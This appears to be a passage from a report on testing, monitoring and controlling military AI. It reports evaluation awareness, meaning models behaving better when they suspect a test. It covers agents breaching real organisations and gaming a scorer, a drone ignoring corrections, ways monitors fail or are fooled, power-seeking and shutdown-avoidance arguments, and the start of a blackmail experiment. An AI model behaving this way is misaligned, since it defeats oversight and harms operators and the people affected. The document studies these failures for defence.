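The rule of three assumes that a system behaves the same in a test as in deployment. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is probably being tested, threatens that assumption and became a prominent problem in 2025. According to CNAS, in some of Anthropic's misalignment tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, up from less than 10 percent for Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5's internal computation associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. That experiment is more worrying than the percentages because it suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on its suspicion that it was being tested.

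Newer models still do this. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote that it was being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 percent at the high setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, according to system card passages quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He expects that without a change of course, later Astra models will always be aware of tests. The 80 percent figure for Sonnet 4.5 and the 50.6 percent figure for Astra come from different tests, so the difference is not evidence of progress.

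If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, the trials it recognises give no information about its behaviour in deployment, and testers should discard them. If 50.6 percent of 3,000 clean trials are discarded, 1,482 remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate roughly doubles to 0.2 percent. An armed force might accept that. But researchers mostly count awareness by reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol did. If the model also recognised the other trials without saying so in its chain of thought, none would remain, and testers could not use the clean record to set any bound.

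A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it was sometimes right. If it attacked only when it had correctly spotted a simulation, the 29.2 percent figure would greatly overstate the danger in real use. AISI treats this as the main limitation of its results. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers stated that parts of their environment were simulated when they weren't, and then acted outside their scope. In a military system, that mistake could be worse than deliberate disobedience, because a drone that mistakes a real war for an exercise may see no reason to hold back.

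People almost always know when they are being evaluated. Every candidate for nuclear duty knows when he is being interviewed, and the officers at Malmstrom certainly knew they were taking a test. So it is unfair to hold evaluation awareness against AI without also holding it against officers. But an officer's superiors can also judge him by years of ordinary work, much of it done when he wasn't thinking about promotion, while a new model has no such history.

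Developers can make tests harder for an AI system to recognize by making them look like ordinary work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes a simulated deployment that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. The paper still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, along with the range of scenarios covered.

OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each complete it while another model simulated the software tools. A judge model then compared real and simulated records in pairs and tried to pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated version 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Astra still showed awareness of being tested more often than Sol, in 9.6 percent of cases against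 2.8 percent. But even among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra received about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking or disabling a monitor. Astra's better behaviour in these tasks therefore doesn't seem to come only from openly expressed awareness.

Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on the rate of such actions for each model, assuming the monitor would have caught such a plan. But each replay covers only the end of a task, so it could easily miss a plan that takes days to unfold.

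An armed force that keeps thorough logs could do the same with its own operations, giving a new model everything the old one saw up to a decision and comparing what the two did next. It could also repeat Anthropic's experiment and suppress a model's awareness of being tested, which nobody can do to a human commander. But all these methods work only if the test contains whatever triggers the bad behaviour, so they could still miss a secret loyalty whose trigger the testers don't know.

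### Battlefields unlike the test

Even a model that never suspected it was being tested could fail in conditions that nobody had tested. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters were flying across the Pacific when their computers crashed at the international date line, disabling navigation, fuel systems and some communications. The pilots got home, and engineers soon fixed the fault. Wood tells the story to show why developers should be open about mistakes, but it also shows the limits of repeated testing. No number of flights on one side of the date line would have revealed the problem. Similarly, the coin-seeking agent would have passed any number of trials with the coin at the right-hand end.

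War makes this harder because conditions change quickly and an enemy looks for the ones in which a system fails. The rule of three assumes that the situations in deployment are drawn at random from those in the test. If one situation in ten thousand triggers a fault, a system will rarely meet that situation by chance, but an enemy who discovers it can recreate it every day. CNAS adds that research is limited on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave, so even the failure rate without an enemy exploiting faults is largely unknown.

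CNAS proposes that governments build test environments that closely copy real military systems and operating conditions, much as armed forces already use closed networks called cyber ranges to practise cyber attack and defence. A copy of a real command network would let testers bring in people to play the enemy and look for failures that occur in only one situation in ten thousand. This depends on armed forces having enough testers, and the US military has been cutting the offices that employ them.

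Realism also makes tests riskier. UK AISI ran one evaluation 122 times across several models, giving the agents access to the live internet. In 10 runs, the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has since changed the security of its evaluations. An hour would be far too long if the agents controlled weapons. A realistic military test therefore needs real isolation, but that isolation is one of the signs by which a model may recognise the test.

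AISI designed its Astra evaluation around attacks that models had recently made on real software. It considers past incidents a valuable guide to what to test for, but warns that a full assessment must also find failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an open technical question. The same difficulty arises with officers, since a selection board in 1960 would have known to ask about drinking and debt, but probably not whether an officer would reinterpret "activated against" to include a radar.

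An armed force can also restrict when and where it uses a system. According to Wood, Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons calls for such limits and for minimum standards of risk and reliability. Test results are much more informative if a system is used only under the conditions in which it was tested. But this restriction also rules out some of the uses that armed forces want most. The Marine Corps agents, for example, are partly meant for units that have lost contact with higher command, which may be the hardest conditions to reproduce beforehand.

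### Systems that keep learning

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replies that the reset argument fails for an AI that keeps learning while it works. Such a system's weights change whenever it does anything, even reading a newspaper, which calls the results of every earlier experiment into question.

Byrnes has in mind what he calls brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AI that would learn continuously as people do. He accepts that current language models don't change their weights as they think. An armed force that uses a language model can therefore keep the same weights it tested throughout a war, whereas a human general will keep changing with experience.

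However, a model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, because it also responds to what it has read so far, including its own notes and messages from other agents. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face went ahead partly because others were doing so, though nobody had retrained them. An hour-long test that starts from a clean state reveals little about an agent with months of accumulated notes. This will matter more as developers sell always-on agents, such as the "dots" that OpenAI built on Astra. Testers could run much longer simulations, or operators could wipe an agent's memory every day, though it would then forget what it had learned about the enemy.

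Armed forces will also want to change the weights. If an enemy adopts new camouflage, a model that recognises targets needs retraining, and the retrained model is a different system from the one that passed. Its operators can run the full set of tests again, which may take only hours if the tests are automated, but a force at war would be tempted to install the update first and test it later. People also change after they are approved, so the Personnel Reliability Program treats their approval as provisional for as long as they serve.

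## Continuous monitoring and the speed of machine action

An armed force that treats its approval of an AI system as provisional has to keep monitoring the system in service, quickly enough to intervene before it does serious harm. A log that nobody reads until the following week may help investigators, but it comes too late to prevent the harm. In principle, an owner can check everything a piece of software does, day and night, and no government has ever been able to monitor a general that closely. But software can also finish doing harm before the people watching it have understood the first alert.

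### Detecting, deciding and stopping in time

For monitoring to prevent harm, someone has to detect the misbehaviour, decide what to do about it and stop it, all before the damage becomes permanent. Counting from the moment the misbehaviour begins, the condition is

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to irreversible harm.

The right-hand side refers to irreversible harm because people can repair many other harms afterwards. A drone that leaves its route can fly back, and an administrator can restore deleted files from a backup, but nobody can undo a bombing.

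The table applies the condition to three cases. All the times are illustrative.

| Case | Detect | Decide | Stop | Total | Time to irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A staff officer plans an unauthorised strike | 2 days | 6 hours | 1 hour | 55 hours | 5 days |
| An AI agent steals data from a network | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 31 minutes | 15 minutes |
| A drone swarm turns on the wrong target | 2 seconds | 15 seconds | 1 second | 18 seconds | 5 seconds |

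The officer is slow because he needs other people to provide aircraft, fuel, weapons and crews. Anyone he asks may report him, so his superiors stop him with 65 hours to spare. The cyber agent needs no help and finishes 16 minutes before anyone cuts off its access. The drone swarm needs only 5 seconds, while its supervisor spends 15 seconds just thinking.

Both AI systems could be stopped in time if software made the decision instead of a person. If software cut off the cyber agent as soon as the monitor raised an alert, the total time would fall to 11 minutes, 4 minutes less than the agent needs. If software locked the swarm's weapons a tenth of a second after detection, the total would be 3.1 seconds. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) includes among the risks of AI weapons that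 a system picks a lethal target using faulty sensors and the operator can't override it in time.

An armed force can also lengthen the time to irreversible harm. It could wait an hour before acting on any target list an AI system writes, or let an agent copy files but not delete them. An hour's delay does little harm when the target is a bridge. But a ship can't delay its defences against incoming missiles by even a few seconds, so monitoring by people suits AI planners and advisers much better than AI weapons in close combat.

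### False alarms

Even a fast monitor is useless if its alarms are nearly always wrong. Suppose an AI system takes a million actions a day, of which one is harmful. A monitor catches 99 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. On an average day it raises

real alarms: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1

false alarms: 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.

Harmful actions are so rare that even this monitor, which is very accurate by most standards, raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. The less often the system misbehaves, the less likely it is that a given alarm is real.

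If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, 1,000 alarms take about 83 hours, or a full shift for each of ten or eleven people. A large armed force could easily staff that. But each reviewer would see a real alarm only about once every ten shifts, after dismissing roughly a thousand false ones, and might well dismiss the real one too. A five-minute review is also too slow in some cases. The cyber agent in the table would finish one minute before the reviewer could stop it.

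Screening people creates the same problem. Most people the Personnel Reliability Program removed from nuclear duties would probably never have misused a weapon. The Defense Department accepted this because it could usually replace them. An army might also accept many false alarms about an AI system if each one barely disrupted its work. A logistics program could pause for a few seconds a thousand times in a million actions with little effect, but a thousand shutdowns a day would make it unusable.

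A second monitor that checked only the actions flagged by the first could reduce false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, the 1,000 false alarms would fall to about one, and the pair would still catch 98 percent of harmful actions. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual but harmless action will often trigger false alarms from both monitors. A monitor may also share the flaws of the model it is watching.

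A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought might save time by detecting a harmful plan before the model acts on it. However, this is harder with GPT-6 Astra because it has greater control over its written reasoning.

### How long detection took in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from another Australian health body and failed. Early on June 19, Canberra time, it broke into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

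OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

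OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect that its agent had breached an Australian government health portal, and another 29 days to tell the government. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, so the harm was probably small, but monitoring did nothing to limit it. The government's own systems also missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and announced that an investigation would also examine why those systems had failed, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

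OpenAI apologised on September 28, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), for the unauthorised access and for its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that OpenAI would monitor new models more closely during training and was reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also accepted that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. An armed force should want the same early notice from its suppliers, because it may be running a similar model in the weeks before the developer reports a fault.

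Anthropic took even longer to find some of its own breaches. In late July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026). The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic didn't discover any of the three until July 24. It notified the affected organisations on July 27 and went public on July 30.

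Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. Anthropic therefore regards the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. But good monitoring should have caught them whatever the cause. O'Neill and Ghaffary write in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the breaches, and that Anthropic admitted it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts.

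In one of these incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, without help from Anthropic. By then, the package had run on 15 real systems. The registry's response was much faster than the weeks both AI companies needed, but still too slow to prevent the harm.

False alarms are a poor excuse for Anthropic's delay. The three incidents involved six test runs, or about one run in 23,500. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of runs would have produced about 141 false alarms alongside the six real ones. At five minutes each, one person could have checked them all in two days. OpenAI's task was much harder, because the same error rate would produce a million false alarms for every billion runs.

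These delays look no better than the one in General Lavelle's case, in which Sergeant Franks's letter arrived about four months after the disputed raids of November 1971. OpenAI's delay was just under two months, and Anthropic's was about three to four months for its earliest incident. Neither company was monitoring these agents continuously in any useful sense. But the agents were in training or tests, and an armed force would presumably watch a deployed weapon more closely.

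### When the link fails

A remote supervisor needs a working communications link. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear-armed torpedo. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the explanation apparently never reached the crew.

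Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, happened to be aboard and helped calm him. The submarine surfaced without firing. Witnesses disagree about the details, including how close Savitsky came to using the weapon.

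By most accounts, Savitsky needed Moscow's permission to fire the nuclear torpedo. If he had fired it without permission, he would have been a rogue commander, though one who sincerely believed his country was at war. Moscow could not have detected or reversed his decision. Once the torpedo was ready, he could have caused irreversible harm within minutes, so a human commander with the right weapon can also act too fast for his superiors. The only check that still worked was another officer aboard the submarine.

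A drone is in a similar position when an enemy jams its radio link. Its operator can't see what it is doing or order it to stop. But its owner can decide in advance what it should do when contact fails. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that an AI agent that misses a scheduled check-in should take only reversible actions until its operator restores contact. For example, a drone could keep flying and taking pictures but could not fire.

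Moscow had a rule for Savitsky too, but he had to follow it in stifling heat with explosions around him. On a drone, a separate controller can keep the weapon locked whatever the AI model concludes about the war. The locks on American nuclear weapons constrain human crews in the same way, but it is easier to fit such a lock to every weapon on a drone than to every rifle in an infantry battalion.

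The lock has to react before the weapon can do irreversible harm. If check-ins are 15 minutes apart, a drone that loses its link just after one has almost 15 minutes before anyone expects to hear from it. A weapon that can do such harm in five seconds should stay locked unless it is receiving a continuous signal from its operator.

Jamming also gives militaries a reason to weaken the rule that drones stop firing when they lose contact. An enemy who knows the rule can use a transmitter to stop a whole fleet from firing. A force under heavy jamming will therefore be tempted to let its drones fire without contact, when nobody can monitor them in time to intervene.

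### A score for the quality of control

Sahoo, a researcher at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, thinks commanders should measure human control of a military AI system throughout a mission, whereas policy usually treats control as something a system either has or lacks. His Control Quality Score runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control) and equals the lowest of six measures. Each measure has its own threshold for alerting the commander.

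| Measure | What it compares | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The operator's intended meaning and the agent's understanding of it | 0.7 |
| Correction | The change in behaviour that a correction produced and the change the operator wanted | 0.6 |
| Beliefs | The agent's confidence in key assessments and the operator's | 0.6 |
| Remaining irreversibility | The agent's hard-to-undo actions so far and the commander's budget for them | 0.3 |
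| Check-ins | The time since the last successful check-in and the longest acceptable gap | 0.5 |
| Swarm coherence | The agents that respond correctly and act consistently with their orders, and the whole swarm | 0.7 |

Many small steps can together commit an agent to something nobody approved, and a monitor that checks each action separately would miss this. The irreversibility measure therefore adds up scores across actions. Each action scores from 0 (such as reading a database) to 1 (such as transmitting permission to release a weapon), and when the running total reaches the commander's budget, the agent has to pause and ask for authorisation.

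As the Control Quality Score falls, software outside the agent restricts what the agent can do. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks the agent more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent can take only reversible actions, and below 0.4 it needs explicit authorisation for every action. Below 0.2, it falls back on a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base. The agent can't argue its way past these limits because it doesn't administer them.

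Sahoo takes the minimum because an average could hide a dangerous fault. Suppose an agent ignores every correction, so its correction measure is 0, but scores a perfect 1 on the other five. Its average would be about 0.83, high enough for the mission to continue normally, but because its minimum is 0, the software puts the agent into the safe state.

However, the minimum shows only the worst fault. It does not reflect the combined effect when two measures fall together, although Sahoo claims it does. An agent with one measure at 0.58 and five at 1 gets the same score as an agent with all six at 0.58, even though the second is clearly in worse condition. A commander would need to see all six measures, which Sahoo's proposed dashboard displays.

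In his worked example, eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. At minute 23, an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data about a valuable target, three of them accept the data as real, and the score drops to 0.64. At minute 28, the commander orders all the drones to disregard the target. One acknowledges the order but shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the target. The score falls to 0.58, and the software limits all eight drones to reversible actions.

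At minute 33 the commander resets the disobedient drone's beliefs about the target, and the drone rebuilds them from sources the operator has verified. The score recovers to 0.71, then to 0.86 at minute 45, when the commander confirms the state of every drone. Nobody can reset a human officer's beliefs this way, so President Truman could not make MacArthur discard his beliefs about China and form new ones from better sources.

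Sahoo invented all these numbers for illustration and acknowledges that the measures still need calibration. The example also seems to calculate one of them inconsistently. At minute 28 the correction measure is 0.67, which is the drone's 40 percent compliance divided by a target of 60 percent, but the values at minutes 0 and 33 aren't divided by a target. Without that division, the score at minute 28 would have been 0.40 instead of 0.58, at the boundary of the next level of restriction. An armed force would have to settle choices like this before it could trust the score.

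The example's timing would also be dangerous for armed drones. Between minutes 23 and 28, three drones treated a false target as real and could still take irreversible actions. Each had an irreversibility budget of 5, enough for five weapon releases if each release uses the maximum of 1. An armed swarm would need much smaller budgets and an automatic restriction as soon as the drones' beliefs diverged from the operator's.

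The score is probably better at detecting an agent that has been misled than one that conceals a wrong goal. The belief measure relies on the agent to report its confidence honestly. Sahoo also wants the system to send small, harmless test orders that look like routine ones, on the theory that an agent will start ignoring minor corrections before it resists major ones. That may be true of a drone that has absorbed false data, but an agent that understood its situation could obey every minor order and resist only a major one.

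### Supervisors who tire or defer

This assumes that the people receiving the alerts use them well. Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, argue in its online journal *War Room* that people won't do this in high-intensity war. They compare human supervisors to Lucy in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, she stuffs the chocolates she can't wrap into her clothes. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to run faster.

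Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to cope in similar ways. They may bundle many small decisions into one approval, accept the machine's recommendations without checking them, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. The armed force could still claim that a human was in control, although the machine would be making most of the choices. Human delays would also make the machine's recommendations outdated. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable.

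Their argument is plausible but includes almost no data. Their most striking evidence concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting bombing targets in Gaza. One user recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and serving only as "a stamp of approval". But according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike are probably incorrect. The paper interprets the way Israel used Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders' policy deserves more of the blame than tired operators do.

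Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

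On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. For wrong advice alone, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. So the cadets deferred to the AI less than Hill and Gerras would lead us to expect, perhaps because of their training, though the experiment can't establish the reason.

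The opposite error was much more common. In 44.4 percent of trials, cadets stuck to a wrong answer after the AI had given them the right one, about the same as the public's 45.1 percent. This matters if the AI is monitoring another system, because a correct warning doesn't help if the supervisor ignores it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, a warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

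The survey also did not put the cadets in the situation that worries Hill and Gerras most. It took a median of 12 minutes, so it reveals little about how people perform in the tenth hour of a shift. No lives depended on the answers, and the researchers could not test whether people miss a problem when the system raises no alert. They also cite earlier research suggesting that people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate. For this reason, a misaligned system that behaved well for months would be hard to supervise.

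Cadets in the experiment also changed their answers more often when told that an adviser had been thoroughly tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when told it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the tests are good, but the result is worrying because any misaligned system in service will presumably have passed its tests, so officers will trust it more than they should.

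### Limits that act without waiting for a person

An armed force can avoid some of these problems by having software enforce limits automatically. The software can cap how many shots a drone fires in a minute, lock its weapons outside a fixed area, or freeze an agent's access if it opens too many files. Software doesn't tire, and it can act within a fraction of a second. These limits also don't depend on knowing the system's goals, so a cap on shots still works if the system has a hidden goal.

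But automatic limits can fail. An outdated boundary may disarm a drone while it is defending soldiers who have moved outside it. A cap on strikes that is right for a patrol will be too low for a major attack, when the commander most needs the drones. And a system allowed to strike ten targets can do a great deal of harm without exceeding any limit if it chooses the wrong ten.

An enemy can also trigger the limits deliberately, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". False data could lower the Control Quality Score until the software restricts the drones, or lead an operator to think a good sensor is compromised, so that a reset erases accurate beliefs. Sahoo suggests keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them randomly within approved ranges. This would make the drones harder for an enemy to manipulate, but also harder for their own commander to predict.

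The limits on the AI also need protection from the force's own staff. Hill and Gerras expect unauthorised changes, and these could include letting the AI handle more decisions automatically when its supervisors are too busy to notice its errors. Requiring a second officer to approve any change would help, although it would slow down a commander who has a good reason to make one.

Where a short pause is safe, software can stop the system first and a person can then decide whether to let it continue. Stopping the system in time no longer depends on how fast that person thinks. A tired reviewer who takes ten minutes only delays the operation, though he could still wrongly let it continue. This would work well for a cyber agent or a system that generates target lists. On a ship under missile attack, a false alarm that stopped the defences for ten seconds could get the ship sunk, so the captain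 might reasonably prefer a monitor that misses more real problems but raises fewer false alarms.

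## Whether AI systems lack political ambition

Monitors and automatic limits would have little disobedience to stop if AI systems had no reason to defy their governments. Some officers have political ambitions. They want office, status, a change of regime or a particular war policy, and may use their troops to get it. A targeting program presumably doesn't want political office, so it seems to lack the motive behind some of the worst cases of military disobedience.

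### The Mukden incident

In 1931 Japan's Kwantung Army was guarding a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Two of its staff officers, Colonel Seishirō Itagaki and Lieutenant Colonel Kanji Ishiwara, believed a war there would be good for Japan. The war minister in Tokyo sent a general to restrain the army, but this only made the two men hurry. On the night of September 18, a lieutenant set off explosives beside the track near Mukden, now Shenyang. The blast was so weak that a train passed over the spot minutes later. The army blamed Chinese saboteurs and attacked the local garrison the next morning.

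General Shigeru Honjō, who commanded the Kwantung Army, had not approved the invasion and was appalled at first, but Ishiwara persuaded him to support it. Within five months the army had overrun the region's major towns. Historians still disagree about how far the plotters acted alone, since many leaders in Tokyo shared their broad aims.

Itagaki and Ishiwara mainly wanted a war policy, but getting it did not hurt their careers. Ishiwara was running operations on the general staff by 1935, and Itagaki became war minister in 1938. Japan never seriously punished either man, though the Allies hanged Itagaki in 1948.

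### An agent with nothing to gain

In Feaver's inequality, an officer shirks when G, his gain from getting his own way, is greater than p × q × C, where p is the chance of being detected, q is the chance of being punished if detected, and C is the severity of the punishment. When Japanese officers plotted the invasion of Manchuria in 1931, Tokyo was almost certain to notice, so p was about 1. But the government did not punish them, so q was close to zero, which made p × q × C close to zero too. For an AI system that nobody can punish, the product is zero from the start.

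If AI lacks ambition, G is zero as well. The condition for defiance is then 0 > 0, which is never true, so it doesn't matter that punishment is impossible. But if G is even slightly above zero, the condition is met, because the right-hand side is still zero. A government can live with an ambitious general as long as he fears the consequences. With AI, it needs a system that has no motive to defy it, or one trained to be so averse to defiance that G is negative, much as honour makes it for some officers.

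The usual argument that G is zero assumes that an AI system has no career, faction or family. This is literally true of careers and families, since a model can't be promoted and has no children to appoint as ministers. It is less clear that AI systems have no factions. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together without any shared politics, because each was trying to fool the same scorer.

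The argument also assumes that nobody trains AI systems to seek office. Developers don't do this deliberately, but they train language models on human writing, which includes many accounts of ambitious generals and stories about machines that take over. CNAS cites evidence that examples of misaligned AI in training data contribute to misaligned behaviour. It worries that the familiar story of a military AI turning on its operators could make such behaviour more likely in real military systems.

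Training could also give a system something close to a war policy. CNAS mentions systems trained for tactical success without regard for strategic stability or the risk of escalation. A planning system trained this way might keep recommending raids because it had learned to win them, and gradually draw its government into a wider war. Ishiwara wanted a wider war, but the system could help bring one about without holding any of his beliefs about Japan's future.

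People conclude from these premises that AI systems lack the motives behind most coups, but most of the soldiers in a coup may not be ambitious either. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson explains an account from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, in which soldiers mainly want to avoid killing each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, the rest of the army goes along. If this is right, an army without any ambition could still carry out a coup for one ambitious person.

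### Power as a means to other goals

An AI system might also seek power without wanting it for its own sake. A system whose only goal is to keep a supply route open can't do that if someone switches it off, and it will do better with more trucks, more fuel and authority over neighbouring units. Staying in operation and acquiring resources are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with almost any other goal.

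Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have tendencies like these unless developers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, added that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, greater intelligence would make a supply system better at getting trucks, but the system would not necessarily see that some things matter more than the route.

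Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For an agent in state s, they write

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the agent's reward for being in state s, and V* is the most reward it could collect from that state onwards. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about the future, and E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

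For example, suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. An agent that can stay in either of two states can choose the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With n states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1), so nine states give 0.9. The agent therefore has more power if it keeps running, whatever its goal.

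The same reasoning suggests that few goals favour being shut down. If shutdown is one of ten possible final states, and only the final state counts, shutdown is the best outcome for about one random reward function in ten. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result about environments in which one choice leaves the agent with more options than another. For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to the states favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

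These results describe optimal policies, meaning the behaviour of an agent that collects as much reward as possible. Real models are not optimal, and Turner and colleagues left extending the theory to trained systems for later work.

### What the theorems leave out

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks people have drawn far too much from such theorems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he accepts that power would help many agents achieve their goals, but denies that this shows they will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that an agent that does seek power might not seek enough to disempower humanity, which is what the best-known arguments about AI catastrophe require.

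He also attacks the method of counting reward functions. He imagines giving an agent access to "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can enter but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the agent's ordinary surroundings, so by Turner's reasoning most agents would go there. If they would, developers can easily retire any dangerous agent. If they wouldn't, because all the sheep-counting states are much the same to them, the number of options is a poor guide to what agents do, including whether they would resist shutdown.

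Thorstad also objects that nobody picks an AI system's goals at random. The theorem shows that if someone shuffled the rewards of an agent that was content to be shut down, the new agent would often avoid shutdown. But most ways of shuffling an aircraft's parts produce something that can't fly, and this is very little evidence about whether real aircraft can. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), similarly argues that the theorems mostly ignore designers' choices.

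These are good objections to using the theorems as forecasts. They weaken the simpler argument about the supply system less, because it doesn't depend on counting anything. The system has one goal, and being switched off would interfere with that goal. Designers also have imperfect control over what a system learns, as the coin-seeking agent showed.

A military AI could also cause serious trouble with less ambition than it would need to disempower humanity. Ishiwara started an invasion without any such aim. An armed force has a serious problem if its supply system seizes another unit's fuel or ignores a recall order, and neither requires much ambition. CNAS describes a risk of "quiet power seeking", in which a model saves passwords or secures lasting access to outside systems so that it can act later, and reports that researchers have already seen precursors to this in leading models.

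It is therefore more useful to ask whether a military AI has scruples like Thorstad's about the bank than whether power would help it. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can describe a moral rule correctly and still break it. Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation in an earlier paper, and his GPT-4o conversation is mostly evidence of understanding.

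### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published Agentic Misalignment, an experiment that tested what models did when they had a chance to act badly. It placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could read employees' emails and send their own. In the best-known scenario, a model with a harmless business goal learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

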